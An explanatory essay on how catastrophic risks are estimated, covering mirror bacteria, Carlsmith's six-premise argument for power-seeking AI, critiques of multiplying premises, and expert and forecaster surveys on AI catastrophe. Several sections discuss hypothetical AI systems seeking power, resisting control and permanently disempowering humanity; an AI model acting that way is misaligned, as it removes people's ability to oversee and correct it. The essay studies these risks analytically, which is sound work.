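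Unlike the mate of the salvage ship, these scientists had looked for reasons they might be wrong. The most obvious was that mirror bacteria would starve, since most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong form for them. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, do not come in left- and right-handed forms, and a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could live on light, carbon dioxide and minerals. Some of the scientists had a professional interest in finding a flaw in the argument. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project.

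The formula from Ord and colleagues applies to warnings too. To cause a catastrophe, a mirror bacterium would have to survive, infect, spread and resist countermeasures. If the warning is wrong about any of these steps, the danger could be much smaller than it looks. But nobody can safely test all the steps together, because that would require making the organism. With recombinant DNA, researchers could try weakened bacteria in a sealed laboratory and loosen the rules gradually.

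The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Waiting does little harm, because no one depends on mirror bacteria and most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. For instance, drugs made of mirror proteins could last longer in the body because enzymes break them down slowly. The scientists did not ask researchers to stop making such molecules. Their warning also passes Hansson's test of alternative causes, since mirror bacteria are very unlikely to appear unless somebody builds them.

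At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which steps toward a mirror cell to restrict. Ting Zhu, a biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* that year that a mirror cell was still very far off and that broad limits could hold back useful research. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins. It would be a major step toward a mirror cell, but it could also make new drugs much easier to produce, so banning it would give up far more potential benefit than banning only the cell.

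## How do arguments about AI build a probability from premises?

Cosmic rays gave physicists billions of years of evidence about collisions like those in their machines. AI has no comparable record, because no earlier technology could make plans of its own. People who want a probability of catastrophe from AI therefore often begin as Kent did with strangelets, by listing the steps that would have to happen. They then estimate the probability of each step and multiply. For three steps *A*, *B* and *C*, the rule is

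P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*).

The last factor is the probability of *C* given that *A* and *B* have happened. The rule is a theorem, so it holds whether or not the steps depend on one another. People disagree about whether anyone can estimate the factors well, and whether the list of steps is the right one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper starts from the idea that money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal. An AI system that makes plans and has the wrong goals may therefore try to take power from people and keep it. Carlsmith divided this worry into six premises about the period up to 2070.

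| Premise | Credence, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
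| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. All six figures are his own judgments, and he described them as unstable. When judging how hard it would be to build safe systems, for example, he noted that developers select systems by their measurable behavior and do not directly control the systems' goals, but he also expected tests to expose many problems before release. He was unsure whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of power, because that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and the world might respond in time.

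The 5% estimate already includes the effect of laws, recalls and bans that might follow early accidents, so it is not quite a baseline risk. Carlsmith set aside the question of which actions would lower the risk, but his list shows where an action could work, because halving any one factor halves the total if the others stay the same.

### How much the answer moves

An error of ten percentage points is small for a guess about events decades away. The table shows how Carlsmith's result changes when his figures change.

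| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Incentives to build the systems: 80% becomes 90% | 5.8% |
| Safe systems much harder to build: 40% becomes 50% | 6.4% |
| Every factor rises by 10 points (the last to 100%) | 12.7% |
| Every factor falls by 10 points | 1.6% |
| The first two premises are certain | 9.9% |

Changing the probability of one premise has little effect on the result, but errors in the same direction compound, and changing all six in the same direction makes the results differ by a factor of about eight. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

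Other people have put their own numbers into the same argument. The AI researcher Rohin Shah got 3%, later revised to about 4%, as he reported in the Alignment Newsletter. The forecaster Eli Lifland got 30% in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, although he gave the first premise the same 65% as Carlsmith. Comparing Lifland's and Carlsmith's estimates premise by premise shows that most of the gap comes from two premises. Lifland put 75% on safe systems being much harder to build and 80% on the damage growing into a permanent loss of power, where Carlsmith put 40% on each. Changing only those two numbers raises Carlsmith's 5% to 19%.

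### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He explained the change in an essay the following year. An overall risk of 5%, with a 65% chance that anyone builds the systems at all, implies that the risk once they exist is only

0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 8%.

Carlsmith realized he did not believe this. He expected to be much more worried than that when facing machines that outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion.

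One objection is that fear is poor evidence. Carlsmith gives the example of people with a phobia of flying. They know they will overestimate the danger once they are on the plane, so they should not raise their estimate in advance. He trusts his later reactions to AI more than theirs to flying because he will have seen more by then. But this reason for revising his estimate was mainly that two of his beliefs conflicted, and either one could have been wrong.

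The essay also describes a limit on how far people should expect their own credences to rise. If someone's beliefs are consistent over time, their expected future credence must equal their current one, so the chance that it will ever grow to *k* times its present size is at most 1/*k*. Someone whose credence is 5% should think there is at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 10%. Carlsmith more than doubled his figure soon after publishing it, and thinks he may have been wrong before.

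### Do long chains push estimates down?

Yudkowsky calls the method the "multiple-stage fallacy" and rejects it altogether. His main example, described in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which made the nomination at most 2% likely. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages, and his chance of nomination was 75% on prediction markets, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

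The first suspected error is a failure to condition on the earlier steps. A candidate who wins four stages against expectations is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances in the remaining stages should rise. The same can happen with AI. Suppose that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of three steps toward disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Looked at separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. But the true probability is

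0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%.

The correct factors are 50%, 82% and 89%, because each step that happens is evidence that control is hard. People find it difficult to imagine being convinced by evidence they have not seen, so they may leave the later factors too low even when they know the rule.

A list can also include steps that are not needed. Silver listed a contested convention as the last stage, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a skeptic can lower the final probability by adding steps. Assigning 50% to every step gives 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Answering 61% to each of Carlsmith's questions would give his 5%.

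These are errors in using the method, and careful people can avoid some of them. Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's multi-step estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that bodies preserved at very low temperatures could later be revived. Kaufman's reply, included with *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, was that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith points out that some outcomes really do require many things to happen, and that a shorter list of premises can hide this. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. He acknowledges that this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

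A survey by the health economist Alex Bates for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* offers a slightly better comparison. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in an argument modeled on Carlsmith's, but assumed that somebody invents the technology and set no deadline. Bates also asked them directly for the probability that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The estimates built from steps were only about a fifth to a quarter lower, but the respondents answered both kinds of question in one survey and may have tried to make their answers match.

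### Do vivid stories and many routes push them up?

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. "An AI system steals money, hires people to build it a laboratory and releases a virus" cannot be more probable than "an AI system causes a disaster", but it is easier to picture. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the detailed story more likely the conjunction fallacy. Breaking a story into steps is a good defense against this mistake because people then notice how much has to happen.

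Carlsmith felt this doubt about his own argument. It seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he expected such visions of the future to be wrong in general. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about AI, which was likely to affect his judgment.

Critics who think Carlsmith's estimate is too low reply that AI could cause disaster in many ways, so ruling out one of them does little to show that AI is safe. Carlsmith accepts that his result is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since people might build such systems without a strong incentive, for instance out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His total also excludes deliberate harm by people using AI. Lifland estimated the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%, and the risk from the route Carlsmith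 describes at 30%.

If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 40%. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that this calculation can overstate the risk. People who are reluctant to go below 5% will overestimate routes whose probability should be 1%, and ten routes at 1% give a total of less than 10%. An alarmist can therefore raise the total by adding routes, just as a skeptic can lower it by adding steps that must all occur. The routes may also not be independent, since whatever makes AI easy to control would probably block several at once.

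Lifland objects to treating catastrophe, rather than safety, as the outcome that requires several steps. To be safe, humanity must reach a situation in which nobody will deploy an AI system that takes over, and one system's failure to take over doesn't achieve that. If reaching it takes three achievements with an 80% chance each, the chance of success is 51%. Modest doubt about each step therefore makes disaster look likely, whereas in Carlsmith's version, where the steps lead to disaster, it makes disaster look unlikely. Carlsmith agrees that such a situation matters, but thinks that estimating the chance of a good future more broadly would bring in many factors unrelated to power-seeking AI. The 51% is right only if humanity would certainly fail without all three achievements. Anyone who uses either version should check that its steps are necessary, and that the probability of success from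 one version and the probability of disaster from the other add up to 100%.

### What if the steps are uncertain too?

Bates made another argument from the survey, based on how much the answers varied. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a study by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord of why people have found no signs of alien civilizations.

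In just over half of the simulations, the risk was below 3%, far less than the 18.7% from multiplying the averages. This is because a single low answer makes the whole product low, however high the other answers are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the result. About 5% of the simulations had a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate. This is a geometric mean, which gives very low values much more influence than an ordinary average does.

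For a decision that has to be made now, that is the wrong average. Suppose a bridge has a 90% chance of having sound cables, in which case the risk that it collapses today is 0.1%, and a 10% chance of having corroded ones, in which case the risk is 50%. The geometric mean is about 0.2%. But the chance of a collapse is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1%,

and out of 1,000 such bridges about 51 would collapse, not two. It is true that this bridge is probably safe. A driver who can't inspect the cables should still act on the 5.1%. The ordinary average of Bates's simulations is much higher than 1.6%, at perhaps 15% by the essay's own account.

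The spread is useful when there is time to learn more, as for a driver who could look at the cables before crossing. Bates recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and preparing a separate strategy for each case. Bates also stresses that 1.6% would not be negligible, and that most efforts to reduce the risk that were worthwhile before would still be worthwhile.

A more serious weakness is that the simulation treats the steps as unrelated, and Bates admits that the method fails if they are related. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to design safely may also think a misbehaving system will be easy to stop. The simulation picks each answer from a different person, so it creates combinations that nobody believes. In the earlier example with three steps, mixing the 90% and 10% answers would bring the average back down from 36.5% to 12.5%. Bates measured how much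 people disagree, but their answers are still judgments.

### Disasters with and without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, question whether a single chain of premises can represent the danger. They argue against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and similar factors in one formula for every case. For example, a system with little autonomy can still do severe harm if people misuse it.

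Arguments about AI catastrophe concern three outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Some of the ways these could happen involve a civilization-scale catastrophe in which harm from AI spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and the survivors cannot preserve or restore what they need. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a disaster that kills billions may still leave people scattered across the world who can adapt and rebuild.

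Other routes involve no catastrophe. People and institutions could keep handing important decisions to AI until they can't realistically take them back, perhaps while living in comfort. Carlsmith's argument might miss such a transfer, because it requires a trillion dollars of damage along the way.

With *E* for an existential outcome and *C* for a civilization-scale catastrophe, the two groups of routes add up as follows:

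P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* without *C*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, that one in ten catastrophes would be irreversible, and that the chance of a quiet loss of control is 2%. The total is then 1% + 2% = 3%. Food stores and shelters that halved the chance of a catastrophe becoming irreversible would lower the total by half a percentage point, but would not reduce the 2% chance of a quiet loss of control.

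Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these probabilities. They compare AI's capabilities with society's ability to control them, but concede that neither has an agreed scale. Their analysis has no measured inputs and relies on judgment about which routes and safeguards matter. It is more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for deciding how much to spend.

### Models that measure some of their inputs

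For harms that already happen, analysts can begin with data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this for attacks, using a model that combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. An attack usually takes several tactics, each with its own probability, so this part of the model is a chain like Carlsmith's.

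The analysts first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how much AI would raise each one, given evidence such as a system's score on a test of hacking skill. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from the ranges the experts consider plausible and calculates the total risk each time, which gives a range for the total risk.

An invented example shows how the increases combine. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. An attempt needs three tactics, which work 50%, 40% and 50% of the time, so 10% of attempts succeed. That makes 100 successful attacks a year. If AI lets each group make 15 attempts and raises the three success rates to 60%, 50% and 60%, the number of successful attacks is

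100 × 15 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 270.

No single quantity rose by more than half, but the harm nearly tripled.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the approach to cyberattacks, using scores from two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. It links the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which quantities depend on which others. Such a network can represent the connections between steps that Bates's simulation ignored. Language models make some of the estimates, which the study compares with those of human experts.

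The test scores are measurements, and records of past attacks can inform the starting figures, but the link between a score and real crime is a judgment, whether a person or a language model makes it. An AI system that solves most of a test's exercises may help a skilled gang very little, or it may let thousands of beginners attempt attacks they otherwise could not have tried. Records of later attacks can show whether the estimates were roughly right, although investigators will often struggle to tell which attackers used AI.

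## What do surveys and forecasting panels say about AI catastrophe?

Carlsmith's 5% was one person's judgment, and one way to check it is to ask other people. Since 2022, researchers have put questions about AI catastrophe to groups ranging from 22 people to several thousand. The groups' typical answers for this century have ranged from about 0.1% to 25%. Much, but not all, of that spread reflects what the organizers asked and whom they invited.

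### Three estimates from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions every month or so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. It also has 60 superforecasters, whose forecasts on short-run questions have proved unusually accurate, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

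The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, closed on June 10, 2026, in which panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe. The survey defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period. Panelists answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

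| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so even the 2% figure amounts to at least 16 million expected deaths. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose safeguards before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

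In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times, and between rounds they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with 272 experts from 37 countries taking part between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-designed weapons. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a whole civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy.

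Assuming nobody adds new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design. Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, followed by concentration of power at 18.0%.

It would be a mistake to combine these figures as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give

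1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

as the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. But the categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs in at least two of them, and catastrophes of different kinds would probably have common causes. The study did not estimate the chance of at least one.

The highest recent figure for the century comes from a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in work on existential risk. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question covered every cause, not only AI. Respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence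 on the future.

### The tournament and the researcher surveys

Four years earlier, the institute behind LEAP ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote about its AI forecasts with the institute. From June to October 2022, the participants made predictions in four stages and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, as LEAP defines it, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

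The institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them work through their differences together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the skeptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved far toward the other.

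The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected one of the best candidates to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point. But when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, the worried group put the probability at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do severe harm rather than whether it ever could.

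The best-known survey of AI researchers, from fall 2023, polled 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause apparently raised the estimates, as the conjunction fallacy would predict.

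Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a more recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that policy view while putting the risk of catastrophe at 1% or at 50%.

Another survey asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded that the existential threat was not their main concern. This is compatible with the 5% estimate from 2023, because someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and a 95% chance of spreading false information worldwide may well name false information as their main worry.

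### Why two estimates for 2030 are so far apart

Within a year of each other, the Delphi study and LEAP both produced figures for 2030 that at first sight hardly seem to describe the same technology.

| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Specialists in AI risk, each rating only the risks they knew | Prominent computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts |
| Event | More than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years |
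| Assumption | No new safeguards | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Type of average | Mean | Median |
| Result for 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks, and at least 10% for 18 of them | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |

The most important difference between LEAP and the Delphi study is how they define a catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires at least 820 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's minimum of one million. The Delphi definition also includes disasters that kill nobody but cause at least 100 billion dollars in damage. If each life is valued at 10 million dollars, a million deaths amount to a loss of 10 trillion dollars, a hundred times that financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at 10 billion dollars, but raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

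Differences in definition do not explain the whole gap, as another LEAP question shows. Panelists estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62% by 2050 and thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, which is lower than the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths are enough to meet the LEAP question's threshold.

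Some of the remaining difference may come from harms that build up gradually rather than in a single event. The Delphi study also counts political damage, which LEAP treats separately from deaths. If progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

The type of average matters too. In the February 2026 survey, the mean was 34% and the median 25%. The gap can be wider when one answer is extreme. If five experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%, their median is 1%, but their mean is 11.3%, nearly all of it from one person. Someone who trusted all five equally should act on the mean, for the same reason that the driver at the bridge should act on 5.1%, but someone who suspected that the highest answer was careless might prefer the median.

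The respondents also had different reasons for taking part. LEAP's organizers looked for people at the top of their fields. The Delphi study recruited partly through a public self-nomination form, and only 163 of the 826 people it invited by email or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do, and that people may worry most about the risks they specialize in. Most respondents to the February 2026 survey had presumably chosen their work because they thought the danger was serious, so selection was even stronger there.

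Profession seems to matter less than such prior concern. In LEAP's early surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts of AI progress, and there were only about as many statistically significant differences between the groups as chance would produce.

The exercises also differ in what they assume about safeguards. The Delphi study's main figures are estimates of baseline risk. LEAP's forecasters, like Carlsmith, could account for any laws or technical protections they expected, which should lower their figures.

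### An estimate of risk reduction

Most surveys of this kind ask only how likely a catastrophe is. The Delphi study also asked how the probabilities would change if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
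| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

If these figures were right, safeguards against dangerous capabilities would reduce the risk by almost 10 percentage points. That reduction would be worth nearly 10 billion dollars at the study's minimum loss of 100 billion dollars, and nearly a trillion dollars at a million deaths, so even a large program could easily be worth its cost.

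However, Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the safeguards short to avoid anchoring the experts on a particular budget, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask which measures would work or what those would cost. The risks that started highest also had the most room to fall. The table therefore shows that experts expect precautions to help, but it can't be used to choose between specific precautions.

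### When 23% was not a probability

LEAP's two scenarios give two answers, and many readers will want one. If *q* is the probability of rapid progress, and we ignore anything between rapid and slow, the median expert's figures imply a risk of catastrophe by 2100 of

*q* × 10% + (1 − *q*) × 2%.

With *q* at 10%, this comes to 2.8%, and with *q* at 50% it comes to 6%.

When the institute published its first LEAP results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. The 23% is therefore a predicted share of the vote and does not give a value for *q*, the probability of rapid progress. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election.

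A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two can be. To adapt one of the examples, suppose a panelist has a credence of 23% in rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it does not. Her best prediction of the vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

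After these criticisms, the institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the design of the question, arguing that the institute can score the forecasts by counting votes even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. They also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which had other support.

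Both points are reasonable, but correcting the report can't establish what the respondents meant. The question came with more than three pages of scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster has said that he misread it. Some respondents probably gave their own credences and others predicted votes, so 23% is not a safe value for *q*, however the report describes it. As titotal suggests, future surveys could ask for the probability directly and add a separate question about votes so that the forecasts can be scored.

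The answer format can affect estimates even more than the question's wording. In one survey, members of the public who estimated extinction risk as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others gave odds instead, after seeing examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. People who have never thought about a question may pick a small number that sounds reasonable, and the smallest percentage that comes to mind is usually 1% or more. Experts have thought about the subject longer, but nobody has shown that they are immune to this effect.

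### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, though no one can check forecasts about 2100 yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

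| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Over all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so their track records don't show that the experts' 3% for extinction deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual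 price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and experts did so by more.

Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a reason to prefer a panel's median to one member's opinion.

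Some later forecasts of AI progress were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a different group, largely junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040. Their median forecasts for five tests related to AI research were mostly right.

LEAP's panelists have come to expect larger effects from AI. The organizers asked them in summer 2025, and again nine months later, how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. By then the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the median expert did. Superforecasters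 also gave a higher chance than experts (70% against 62%) of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. The large differences between the two groups in 2022 may therefore not reflect what they believe now.

Forecasters can underestimate AI progress without underestimating the danger to the same degree. By the formula above, a forecaster who raised the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 50% would roughly double their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, from 2.8% to 6%. That change is substantial, but far too small to turn the skeptics' 0.12% into the worried group's 20%. Most of the gap between the two groups depends on what people think highly capable AI would do, which test scores don't measure.

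The tournament's organizers have not yet been able to use short-run accuracy to tell whose long-run estimates to trust, as they had hoped to do. The correlations between participants' scores on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. There were only 38 resolved questions, many of them about other subjects, so the analysis could have missed a weak relationship. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030.

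## Are these probabilities reliable enough to guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to the state limiting what people may do because of such forecasts, but not to people making them or companies using them.

A government that restricts something owes an explanation to the people it disadvantages. If it stops developers from releasing AI models for anyone to download, people who would have benefited will ask why. "Forecasters put the risk at 10%" is not an adequate answer unless the forecasters can show how they arrived at that number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they can't, because they have no relevant past cases, no reliable theory and no track record that would justify trusting their judgment.

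### No past cases and no theory

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class of similar drivers. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which is still accurate enough for pricing. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people, or whether people would lose control of it.

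Human extinction from an asteroid strike also has no precedent, but scientists can estimate the risk fairly well. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. These methods work because an asteroid strike is a purely physical event. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Some forecasters assume that AI will match people once it performs as many computations as a brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the ones behind the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control such an AI.

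Even plenty of data may not give a reliable probability without a theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to a death toll of all humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism causes extinction within 50 years. But measured in powers of ten, the extension is more than twice as long as the range the data cover, and a slight bend in the curve could make that probability a thousand times smaller.

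Molly Hickman, then at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that many serious risks have no good reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to judge whether a conflict might become nuclear. She also describes Metaculus's forecasts about Ukraine. On December 15, 2021, forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by January 28 and 70% by February 11, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on February 24.

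That is good evidence that forecasts can be useful for unusual events. It is weaker evidence about AI, because history contains many invasions and the forecasters learned the answer within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, and they say geopolitical events differ from extinction from AI in degree.

### Can a track record show whom to trust?

Forecasters who can't explain an estimate may still ask people to trust it because their earlier forecasts were accurate. There are two common ways to measure accuracy.

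The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The same forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

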